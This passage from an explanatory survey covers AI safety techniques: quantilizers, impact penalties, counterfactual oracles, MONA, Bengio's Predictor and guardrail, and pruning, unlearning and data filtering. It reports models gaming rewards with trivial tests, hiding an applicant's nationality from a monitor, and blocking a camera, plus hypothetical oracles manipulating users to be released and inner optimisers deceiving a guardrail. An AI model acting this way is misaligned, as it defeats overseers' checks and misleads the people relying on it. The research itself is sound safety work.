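Language models make γ easier to obtain, since most of their plans already resemble human ones. A comment beneath *Explained simply quantilizers* describes drawing N answers from the model and returning the one with the highest score, which is nearly as good as a true quantilizer and simpler to build. An answer can be returned only if it is drawn, so its chance of being returned is at most N times its chance of appearing in a single draw. Picking the best of 100 answers therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01.

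Search programs like AlphaEvolve lose this protection because they put winning answers into the next prompt. Six rounds of picking the best of ten can make a particular sequence of answers up to 10⁶ times more likely than without selection.

The same comment mentions a related method, the KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence). When developers train a model with reinforcement learning on human ratings, they usually subtract this penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. It measures the average logarithm of the change in probability, so it does not cap the change for any single answer. Raising the chance of a disaster from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 requires a KL divergence of only about 0.08. Picking the better of two random answers produces a larger divergence, about 0.19, yet it can at most double the chance of a disaster. A small KL penalty is therefore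 no evidence that rare harmful answers have stayed rare.

Direct evidence is harder to find. *Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design people could build. Carey's games don't show whether a quantilizer built from a 2026 language model would write better or safer plans than the model alone. A useful test would be to draw thousands of plans from one model, select among them at different values of *q* using a deliberately flawed evaluator, and have people who never saw the evaluator's scores judge the results.

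### Penalties for side effects

An impact penalty limits what a plan changes. Yudkowsky favours pursuing one because "big impact" may be much simpler to define than "bad impact", which depends on everything people care about. An AI that avoids all big effects, or checks them with its user first, would avoid the big bad ones. In a comment on Yudkowsky's list of problems, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says he would prefer to have people reject plans with huge side effects and let the system learn from those rejections. The two disagree about how much of the problem ordinary machine learning can handle.

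The best-known formula comes from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, which Turner published with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli in 2019. Alongside its real task, the system receives a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. It then maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / Z) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the reward for the real task, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the system could earn on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and pursued that goal from then on. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Z scales it. If two auxiliary goals are worth 10 and 8 after doing nothing, and 4 and 9 after some action, the values change by 6 and 1, so the penalty is 7λ/Z. Gains count as well as losses, so the formula penalises getting hold of the city's budget accounts, which would help with almost any goal. The formula is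 therefore close to a direct penalty on power in Turner's sense.

Comparing the system's actions with doing nothing avoids penalising it for events it didn't cause. If the penalty measured distance from the starting state instead, the system would have a reason to stop people from changing anything. The comparison starts afresh at each step because a system compared with a world in which it had never acted could lower its penalty by undoing its own good work, for example by letting a patient die after curing them.

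In one of the paper's gridworlds, a system has to reach a goal square, and a box stands in the way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it cannot be moved again. An ordinary reinforcement learner takes that route. With the penalty, the system takes a longer route that leaves the box movable, even though nobody told it that boxes matter and its auxiliary goals were random. A box stuck in a corner puts many future states out of reach, which changes how well the system could achieve nearly any goal.

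The penalty has several known weaknesses:

- Doing nothing can be dangerous. For a system driving a car at speed, the baseline is a crash.
- The formula measures only the system's own abilities. Armstrong pointed out that it could build a helper and then handicap itself, so that its own scores barely change while the helper does as it likes.
- Some large effects are the whole point. Preventing hundreds of deaths changes a city, and a λ high enough to rule out every large effect would also rule that out.
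- A system may minimise impact too hard. Yudkowsky's examples include freezing everything within reach so that nothing changes, and altering people's brains so that they don't notice their cars are pink.

If a tool only displays plans, penalising the act of display would have no effect, because displaying text changes almost nothing. The penalty has to apply to the forecast results of carrying out the plan, and the forecast may leave out the same side effects that the evaluator does.

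| Method | What it bounds | What designers need to know first | Performance given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on time or computing | Effort, in the parts it covers | Which resources and subprocesses to cover | Answers that a longer search would find |
| Satisficing | How good a result must be, but not how the system gets it | What score is good enough | Anything above the threshold |
| Quantilizer | How much likelier any option becomes | A safe source of ordinary options and its rate of harm | Answers that are very rare among ordinary options |
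| KL penalty | Average change from the original model | A safe original model | Depends on the strength of the penalty |
| Impact penalty | Change in the ability to reach other goals | A safe way of doing nothing, and suitable auxiliary goals | Plans with large effects, and time spent on detours |

Problem A needs only the cap, because its outputs can't do much harm and a quantilizer would throw away the rare procedures that make the search worthwhile. On Problem B, the department could draw a hundred plans from a language model, discard any that would take over budgets or powers the city can't easily recover, and choose the best of the rest. The chosen plan would probably be better than one an average official would write, and the chance of a disaster would be at most a hundred times the model's ordinary rate, whatever that is.

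## Training a predictor with no stake in what its answers cause

A language model's training affects how often it ordinarily writes disastrous plans, and some training signals reward a model for steering events as well as describing them.

Suppose a model forecasts every Monday how many influenza patients a city's hospitals will admit that week, and its developers reward it for accuracy. The model can earn more reward by understanding influenza better or by making forecasts that come true because people act on them. For example, if a forecast of 40 admissions leads the hospitals to prepare 40 beds and turn away the 41st patient, the forecast will look accurate. Training reinforces both methods because the reward depends only on how close the forecast was. After enough rounds, the model may become skilled at picking numbers that hospitals will make true, even though its developers didn't intend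 this.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, make the pessimistic assumption that an oracle is extremely intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would lead its users to release it and let it collect the maximum reward. An oracle that maximises reward will give that answer. Its users could remove the incentive to manipulate them by switching it off before reading anything, but then it would never earn a reward and would have no reason to give useful answers either.

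Their "counterfactual oracle" gets round this with rare, random erasures. Most of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0 as soon as it has answered, and only then do people read the answer. In an erasure, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system records the answer, waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

Here F is the quantity being predicted, *o* is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose average is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. One example is −(F − o)². If F is equally likely to be 100 or 200, the average penalty is 2,500 for an answer of 150 and 5,000 for an answer of 100.

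The oracle maximizes its expected reward by giving the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads its answer. A manipulative answer gains nothing, because the oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company due to earn 6 would earn 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network learned only from erasures, when nobody read the forecast. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on the public forecasts did not, because publishing them changed the profits.

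With the same numbers, ordinary training that rewarded a network on its public forecasts could lead it to settle on 10.5 for this company. That forecast would be perfectly accurate, since 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5, but it would be 75 per cent above what the company would have earned had no forecast been published.

A counterfactual oracle works well for warnings. If it predicts 300 influenza deaths in a winter when nobody reads its answer, the city can try to prevent them. It is much less suited to writing plans, because people can't carry out a plan they haven't read. The department could write its own plan and ask how many deaths would follow, but it would then have to carry out that plan during every erasure so that the automatic system could measure the result. The department also couldn't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first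 oracle might expect this and predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

The oracle also learns slowly. If it is asked one question a week and each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being erased and scored, it gets a scored answer about once every two years. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only inside the oracle's planning model of the world, so users never lose a real answer. The accuracy of the forecasts then depends on how well that model represents a world in which nobody sees them.

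Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that can only choose from a short list of safe answers, such as "yes" and "no". People do read these answers, so each reward must depend on only one answer. An oracle whose reward depended on a series of answers could assemble a harmful message from harmless pieces. Two oracles that supply five bits each could do the same together if the second answers before the first has received its reward.

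### A sealed room and a short episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) applies the same restriction to an agent that holds a whole conversation. A human operator sits with the computer in a sealed room, types requests, reads the replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and the agent gets 0 for any steps that remain. The agent tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. A plan to take over a company's servers next month can't increase that reward, because the rewards are fixed before the plan affects anything outside the room.

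Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to the argument that almost any capable agent will seek power. But the exception holds only if the agent believes that outside events can't affect its reward, and the agent has to learn its beliefs from experience. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer's memory, past episodes can't show whether the reward is the number the operator types or whatever number the memory eventually holds. An agent that believed the second theory might trick the operator into starting something outside that later tampers with the memory.

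The proposed fix favours theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that uses ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = ½, a theory that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight. Keeping track of the outside world as well as the room should take extra memory, so the dangerous theory should start with much less weight.

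Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless theories approaches 1. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate dangerous theory needs more memory than the true one. Their evidence for this assumption is indirect. Among the better agents on a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tests, memory use rose with the size of the environment. The theorem also does not cover early episodes, before the agent has settled.

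The researchers also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who takes over in some episodes. No one could run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside a huge number of alternatives, but they hope practical systems can copy the design.

The operator also rewards convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because operators who discover a faulty answer can learn from it and try again. They might use the next episode to ask for the best argument against a new proposal. That works well for a mathematical argument, but the operator might discover a fault in an influenza plan only in February, after people have died, even though the agent never tried to gain power.

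### Approval instead of outcomes

Developers can train language models with a similarly short horizon. The Google DeepMind paper *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to counter cheating that takes several steps, each of which would achieve little without the others. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action for its immediate reward plus the rewards that later steps bring. MONA counts only

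r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward for action *a* in state *s*, and A is a judge's estimate of how much the action will help later. The judge can be a person, a model or a hand-written rule, and can take as long as a research project. But the judge must not look at what the action actually led to.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Valid tests earn 1 point, however easy they are, and a program that passes them earns another. With thorough tests, the model's program passes 60 per cent of the time, so the total averages 1.6 points. With trivial tests it always passes, for a total of 2, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the program's point doesn't count towards the choice of tests. If the judge adds 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.2 for trivial ones, thorough tests score 1.8 and trivial ones 1.2. Even if the judge can't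 tell the two apart, both score the same, and training no longer pushes the model towards trivial tests.

One of the paper's three experiments used a two-step task like this, with models based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Farquhar and colleagues ran the training ten times with each method. The models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning received high measured rewards, but their programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests, because the models had learned to write tests that all had the same correct output. The MONA models received less measured reward but wrote much better programs.

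The other two experiments had the same pattern:

- **Loan applications.** A model rewrote each application and then decided whether to accept it. A monitor looked for mentions of the applicant's nationality, which affected how well the simulated loans performed. Ordinary training taught the model to encode the nationality secretly in the rewritten text and use it in the decision. MONA did not.
- **A camera in a gridworld.** A small system earned reward for delivering a block while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera first and then score twice. With MONA, it scored once, as intended.

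Behaviour improved when the judge had better foresight, though even noisy approval could work well. When approval depended on observed outcomes, multi-step cheating could return despite the short horizon.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA system has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The system still has an incentive to influence the judge, so MONA can't prevent cheating in a single step, such as flattering a user who rates the answer. It doesn't remove goals that the model picked up elsewhere in training, either.

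MONA can also reduce performance. In 2016, top players first thought move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol was a blunder, but later recognised it as brilliant. A human judge would probably have given it little approval. Because of this drawback, and because they consider the current dangers of strange strategies limited, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems. They built their environments to make multi-step cheating easy to study, so their results are weak evidence of how much MONA would reduce performance on ordinary work.

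### Scientist AI: claims, facts and probabilities

MONA still trains a system to win someone's approval. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which would instead be trained only to explain a fixed body of evidence. Its world model would generate theories to explain data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They proposed using it to help scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help researchers build more capable AI more safely. To keep its forecasts from influencing events, the system could predict what would happen in a world where it did not exist or had no effect, much as a counterfactual oracle does.

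The 2025 proposal contained no equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) supplies the mathematics for one component, the Predictor, a model that gives probabilities for statements and is not meant to choose those probabilities for their effects. Bengio and colleagues think ordinary language models can acquire goals from training on human text, which may teach them to imitate human drives, and from training on human ratings, which rewards them for their effect on the raters.

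Before training, a program turns all the source text into statements that are either true or false. Most of these record that someone said something, with the source and date. For example, a sentence from a Flat Earth Society web page becomes "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025" followed by the claim, which makes the record true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, program outputs, and proven statements enter the data as facts.

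The Predictor must still learn which claims are true. A second model, the Explainer, suggests hidden facts that could account for the records. Whenever a record shows that someone claimed *x*, the Explainer has to include "*x* is true" among the possible explanations, and the Predictor estimates the probability that *x* is true. A user can then ask whether *x* is true rather than what an expert would say about it.

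The target for these probabilities comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. If P₀ holds the probabilities before any evidence and D is the dataset, the target for statement *y* in context *x* is

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

Suppose the claim that ventilation in schools reduces influenza starts with a probability of 50 per cent, and a researcher is four times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. Three independent reports bring the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98 per cent. If two of them only repeat the third, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. A report from a ventilation company that would make the claim whether or not it was true leaves the probability unchanged. A model trained to imitate text would mainly learn how often people write the claim.

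Bengio and colleagues call the Bayesian answer honest because it doesn't depend on what effects it will have. It can still be wrong if the data are poor. They must also assume that the Predictor will learn the difference between "*x* is true" and "people say *x*" in fields with few confirmed facts. They argue that one fact can explain claims by many people in many languages, so it accounts for the data more compactly than a separate explanation for each claim. This argument seems weakest where many people share the same mistake, because "most people believe *x*" may explain their claims just as compactly. They treat the assumption as something to test. They state what converting the text must achieve, but don't give a finished algorithm.

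### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariant training means that no signal rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor for what its deployed answers cause. The rule applies to choosing which version to release as well as to adjusting weights. Suppose a company tries three versions in three cities and keeps the one whose city had the fewest influenza deaths. Despite its good intentions, the company has broken the rule, because it selected a Predictor for the effects of its answers.

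The Predictor may still learn to answer questions about consequences, such as how many people would die if the city closed its schools. Training penalises it for departing from the Bayesian answer, not for the deaths. Developers can also record what happened after an answer and add it to a larger dataset for a later training run.

Bengio and colleagues formalize the rule using symmetry. They require training to treat possible futures alike when swapping them leaves the past and the starting probabilities unchanged. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's published forecast affects the odds of each direction. Swapping "up" with "down" mirrors the number's path. A Predictor that respects this symmetry can't steer the number towards +10 from every side, because it would have to steer it equally hard towards −10.

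However, it could steer the number towards 0, because the mirror leaves 0 where it is. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries apply to a real harm, which the paper does not analyse. The requirement is also hard to verify from a model's answers.

### The guardrail

The Predictor ignores the consequences of its answers, but before releasing an answer, the scaffold around it checks whether doing so would make a specified harm, H, more likely. The scaffold has the Predictor estimate the probability of H, p, once assuming that people receive the answer and once assuming that they don't. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, log(p / (1 − p)), by at least a set threshold, α.

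Measuring risk in log-odds means that a tiny rise in the risk of harm can block an answer when a much larger rise would not. With α = 1, a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 blocks an answer because the log-odds go up by about 1.1, but a rise from 10 per cent to 20 per cent does not, because they go up by only about 0.8. Designers who worry about common harms therefore need a much smaller α.

The rule also treats silence as safe, which is true when the Predictor withholds a recipe for a toxin but not when it withholds a warning that the city's vaccine has spoiled. Bengio and colleagues say that cases like the warning need a separate analysis. People also have to define H. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand a strong optimiser would arguably solve the whole alignment problem, but they think an imperfect one will do here because training never pushes the Predictor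 towards H or away from it.

### The 2026 safety bound

Since the guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, a Predictor that underestimated the right risks would approve its own harmful answers. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than an agreed limit, compared with never answering at all. Their main theorem limits how likely training is to produce one:

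P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both terms depend on grouping all possible Predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the Bayesian ones.

- R_shell describes networks before training, when their weights are still random. Within each band, some fraction of these networks is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest such fraction in any band.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within a band.

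Suppose, for illustration, that at most one network in a billion is dangerous in any band and that training can multiply this fraction by at most C_bad = 1,000. The chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most 1,000 × one in a billion, or one in a million. If C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1 and would give no assurance of safety.

The proof is short. At any moment in training, the Predictor is in some band. Its chance of being dangerous there is at most C_bad times the original fraction, which is itself at most R_shell. The average over the bands is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. It is harder to determine whether C_bad and R_shell are small.

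Bengio and colleagues don't estimate either term for a real model, and say that neither can be directly computed in practice. Counting dangerous networks in a random sample wouldn't work, because hardly any random network has a loss as low as a trained network's. They suggest searching narrow bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would disprove a claim that R_shell is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

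They expect R_shell to be small because a serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them as safe, or 10,000 mistakes in total. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

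Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Real mistakes often share a cause. A Predictor that wrongly believed it was harmless to encourage a user to cut off friends might approve all 10,000 messages for that one reason. If 1 per cent of Predictors held this belief, the fraction would be 1 in 100. The value of R_shell therefore depends heavily on whether a dangerous pattern needs thousands of separate errors or one general error.

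According to the paper, C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal that favours dangerous Predictors, so training could concentrate on them only by accident. This could happen if the features that make a network easy to train also tend to make it dangerous. The paper proposes checking whether measurements available during training, such as the size of the weight adjustments, help predict which networks are dangerous.

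A simpler result in the paper needs neither term. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the Bayesian answers, so it will be safe if those answers are safe behind the guardrail. That condition also needs checking, because small risks from many acceptable answers can add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and these effects were additive, the odds of harm would be about 22,000 times higher.

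### Three objections

An inner optimiser is a goal-pursuing process that arises inside a model during training without anyone specifying it. One might form inside a Predictor and answer ordinary questions well, but give deceptive answers when the guardrail queries it about harm. Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound applies whatever causes the errors. The inner optimiser would still have to produce a rare, coordinated pattern of errors, which nothing in training would favour. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long deception harder.

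This reply is less convincing for an inner optimiser than for random errors, because a single compact goal could coordinate thousands of lies, just as a single false belief could produce thousands of mistakes. Whether training tends to find such goals is an empirical question, and the theorem's C_bad term implicitly depends on the answer.

Another objection is that publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose a clinic has an 80 per cent chance of being overcrowded on Saturday if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a probability *q* lowers that chance to 0.8 − 0.6*q*. A published forecast of 80 per cent would be badly wrong, because it would reduce the chance to 32 per cent. The only forecast that stays accurate after people read it is 50 per cent.

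Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating a published answer as an action in the world. The Predictor estimates what would follow from each possible announcement, and the scaffold looks for one that would remain correct. Sometimes several would. For example, if forecasting a vaccine shortage caused panic buying, "10 per cent" and "90 per cent" might both come true once published. The scaffold must then choose by a written rule, such as picking the forecast that leads to less harm. If no forecast would remain correct, it can publish the one with the smallest error. The scaffold makes these choices based on consequences in code that people can read and audit, and they are never used as a training signal.

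The last objection is that a model may have beliefs that it does not or cannot put into words. Researchers call the problem of uncovering them "eliciting latent knowledge". In the proposed design, the Explainer must state its reasons as sentences, the Predictor gives each sentence a probability, and those probabilities determine the final answer. A false reason should therefore conflict with other statements and raise the loss. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, since a network could still contain beliefs that no sentence in the system expresses.

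### What the safety argument excludes

The theorem covers harm that comes from coordinated errors inside one Predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave out several other sources of harm:

- people who deliberately use an honest Predictor to do harm
- honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- agents that developers build on top of a Predictor
- hostile questions, and text that tries to take control of the system
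- data or starting probabilities that someone has rigged
- hazards that the data don't reveal, so that even the ideal Bayesian answer misses them
- several Predictors that interact.

Misuse and unintended errors matter a great deal for the influenza problem. A hostile government could use an accurate Predictor to learn which neighbourhoods an outbreak would hurt most. The Predictor could also miss a new strain because no hospital had recorded it yet, and the bound would not include the resulting deaths.

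### What a developer gives up

Bengio and colleagues argue that converting text into attributed claims loses no information. A good Predictor could in principle still reproduce an ordinary language model's next-word guesses by giving a probability to each statement about what the next word will be. They have not tested this on a trained system, and the 2026 paper reports no trained Predictor.

A real Predictor would be expensive to train and run. Developers would have to convert an enormous body of text and train a new network on it, because the design does not start from an existing language model. Exact Bayesian answers are infeasible to compute, and approximating them by averaging over many of the Explainer's suggestions takes extra computing for each question.

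Developers would also have to give up reinforcement learning on the outcomes of the Predictor's own actions. How much they lose depends on how quickly outcomes arrive. A programming agent can run its code, see the result within seconds and repeat this thousands of times a day, so it would lose a lot of training data. Someone planning for influenza gets one result a year and would lose little. On the matrix problem, another model would have to write the candidates. The evaluator already gives exact answers, so a Predictor would mainly save time by guessing which candidates are worth running.

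Bengio and colleagues think a scaffold can recover some of the lost ability by searching databases, running simulations and passing the results to the Predictor as evidence. A learned component may choose which tool to call, as long as its training rewards better predictions and not effects on the world. If developers train the Predictor itself on the results of its actions, the safety argument no longer applies.

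A first test could use less compute by fine-tuning an existing language model on attributed claims with the new training objective. Bengio and colleagues say this could provide evidence about whether the approach improves safety and accuracy, and they suggest comparing answers to questions that differ only in form. A researcher could ask the model how likely it is that a popular remedy works, and then how likely it is that a health magazine would say it works. If the two answers stayed equal even for remedies that trials had shown to be useless, the model would still be reporting what people write.

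## Cutting skills and goals out of a general model

Developers could start with a working general model and remove whatever the bounded task doesn't require, instead of training a Predictor from scratch. A tool for Problem A doesn't need skills in chemistry or persuasion, and without them it could do less harm if its goal turned out to be wrong.

### Why a narrow skill may need broad training

Developers can't always avoid cutting by training a network only on the domain they care about. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) built a task on which this approach fails.

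A network reads a string of 64 bits and has to compute whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of 1s. Four extra control bits indicate which positions count. Each control bit stands for its own group of four positions, and the groups don't overlap. The network therefore computes the parity (odd or even) of four bits when one control bit is on, and of 16 bits when all four are on. It has to learn which positions belong to each group from examples with correct answers.

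Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the four easy tasks and the hard one. Within two billion examples, 27 of them learned the hard task, usually in the first 200 million. Of the 40 networks trained on the hard task alone, none learned it in two billion examples, although that gave them five times as many examples of it as the mixed training did.

On the hard task, a network that has found 15 of the 16 right positions scores no better than one that has found none, because the last bit can reverse the answer. Training therefore has almost no partial progress to reinforce. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. The easy examples let the network find each group of four separately, and the hard task then only requires combining four known parities. For example, if three groups are odd and one is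 even, the total is odd.

Michaud and colleagues think the networks compute the four small parities in one layer and combine them in the next. Networks with a single hidden layer learned the hard task much more slowly, and only 19 of 40 learned it at all. Widening that layer to give them as many weights as the larger networks didn't help, and only 16 of 40 learned the task.

Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a huge library of text. AlphaFold also became excellent at one job without learning most others. Broad training matters when a hard skill depends on easier ones that the narrow data don't cover separately. Problem A may be such a case for a language model, since writing a good search program takes algebra, programming and enough English to follow the instructions.

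### Pruning a trained network

If a skill needs broad training, developers can train a general model and then prune it by deleting parts such as individual neurons. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues tested that on networks that had learned two separate families of parity tasks. They wanted to keep the hard task from one family and remove the hard task from the other. They scored each neuron by how much removing it changed the error on the task they wanted to keep, then deleted the lowest-scoring neurons.

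Performance on the wanted task soon fell, but a little retraining could restore it. The researchers then pruned as far as the wanted task allowed, but they could often recover some of the unwanted skill too. How tangled the two skills were depended on a network's random starting weights, and in some networks they separated cleanly.

A penalty on whole neurons untangled them better. The researchers trained the network further on the wanted task while adding a multiple of this quantity to its error:

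R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σᵢ θᵢ²)

Here *g* runs over the neurons, and the θᵢ are each neuron's weights. A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds 5 to the penalty. The penalty pushes just as hard on a neuron's weights as they get smaller, so the weights of neurons that contribute little to the wanted task shrink to zero. After 10,000 training steps with this penalty, Michaud and colleagues could prune more neurons and no longer recover the unwanted skill.

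They then moved to more natural data, handwritten digits, where the narrow task was to recognise only the even ones with at least 97 per cent accuracy. They compared pruning with distillation, which trains a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher", and with training a small network from scratch. For a given size, pruned networks needed fewer examples. Pruning also reliably produced networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons that met the target, which the other methods could not do.

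Pruning also gave the best results on Python code. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with about a billion weights, and retrained it on Python files. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned model predicted Python text better than models they trained from scratch or distilled from a larger Llama model. They call this result tentative because they didn't tune the training settings for each model.

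The choice of which parts to delete mattered very little. In one comparison, the researchers removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers, then retrained the model. Retraining brought the prediction error back to the original model's level of about 1.3 when they had removed the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, and to 1.301 when they had removed parts at random. The model apparently had no separate set of "Python neurons", or at least none that this method could find.

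Michaud and colleagues did not test the digit and Python models outside their domains, so we know the models were small and competent, but not whether they were narrow. The pruned Python model might still have been able to write a persuasive letter, or might have relearned how to after a few examples. This is a real concern because random pruning succeeded, and it removes parts without regard to what they do, so it does not target unwanted skills. If anything made the model narrower, it may have been the retraining on Python.

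A more basic doubt is whether a narrow system can be as strong as a general one. If a general model is a large collection of mechanisms for specific tasks, developers should be able to transfer the few they need into a smaller network. But if its ability comes from a single unified algorithm, matching it with a narrow system could be very hard.

### Removing one subject from a model

Most other research on cutting skills tries instead to remove one hazardous subject and leave everything else. Researchers test the result by retraining the model on text about the removed subject and measuring how much text it takes to bring the skill back. If a small amount is enough, that suggests the method hid the skill without removing it.

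Unlearning, which adjusts the weights of a finished model, often fails this test. A common method, RMU, trains the model so that text on the unwanted subject scrambles its internal activity, while its activity on other text stays much the same. RMU takes little computing, but retraining quickly reverses it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model can behave as if it lacks a skill and still retain it. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model recovered the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A network with random weights, trained on the same oracle outputs, learned Korean about as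 slowly as the oracle did, so copying the behaviour into new weights had not carried over the hidden skill.

Developers don't usually have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher instead. Distilling it into a fresh network made the removed skill much harder to restore. A cheaper version damages the unlearned model and repairs it by distillation, starting from the weights

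θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

where N is random noise, α sets how much damage to do and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40 per cent of its old value and gains 6 per cent of a random one. More damage makes the removal last better but takes more computing to repair. At its strongest setting, on language and arithmetic tasks, the method resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 per cent of the computing.

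The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model, with a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge. It made that knowledge harder to restore but lowered the score on a broad test of academic subjects by 4.88 per cent on average, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little distillation, because they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the model's original training.

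### Keeping the subject out from the start

Developers can instead filter the training text so that the model never learns the unwanted subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for a hazardous area of biology in *Deep Ignorance*, using models with 6.9 billion weights. Their stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, a little over 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set. A milder version passed some flagged documents to a small classifier for a second check. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

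The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about the removed subject, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid an alternative safeguard but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

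O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 steps is a lot in absolute terms, since anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands. Good training text may be harder to get. The collection they used for retraining, together with its related tests, had cost more than $200,000 to make.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving biology. An article about greenhouse farming might lose a phrase about food poisoning but keep everything else.

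The largest model had 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Document filtering reduced effective compute only about 30-fold. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, slightly below the unfiltered model in biology, and about the same in other subjects. Restoring its medical ability took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU.

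Rathi and Radford also found that models that lacked this knowledge were easier to teach to refuse medical questions, perhaps because they only had to separate familiar material from unfamiliar. But they were poor at telling infectious disease from neurology, so a developer who wanted a tool to discuss one and refuse the other would have to decide this before filtering.

Filters can miss text about an unwanted subject, which the model may then learn from, and filters that are too broad discard useful material. A third approach is meant to tolerate such mistakes by controlling where in the network learning happens. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed limiting which weights each training example can adjust. Text about an unwanted subject adjusts only a reserved part of the network, which the developer deletes after training.

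In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved this method and used it to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. In each block of the network, they reserved one of 32 attention heads, which combine information from different words, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only these parts. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parts off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles updated the whole network as usual. At the end, they set the reserved weights to zero.

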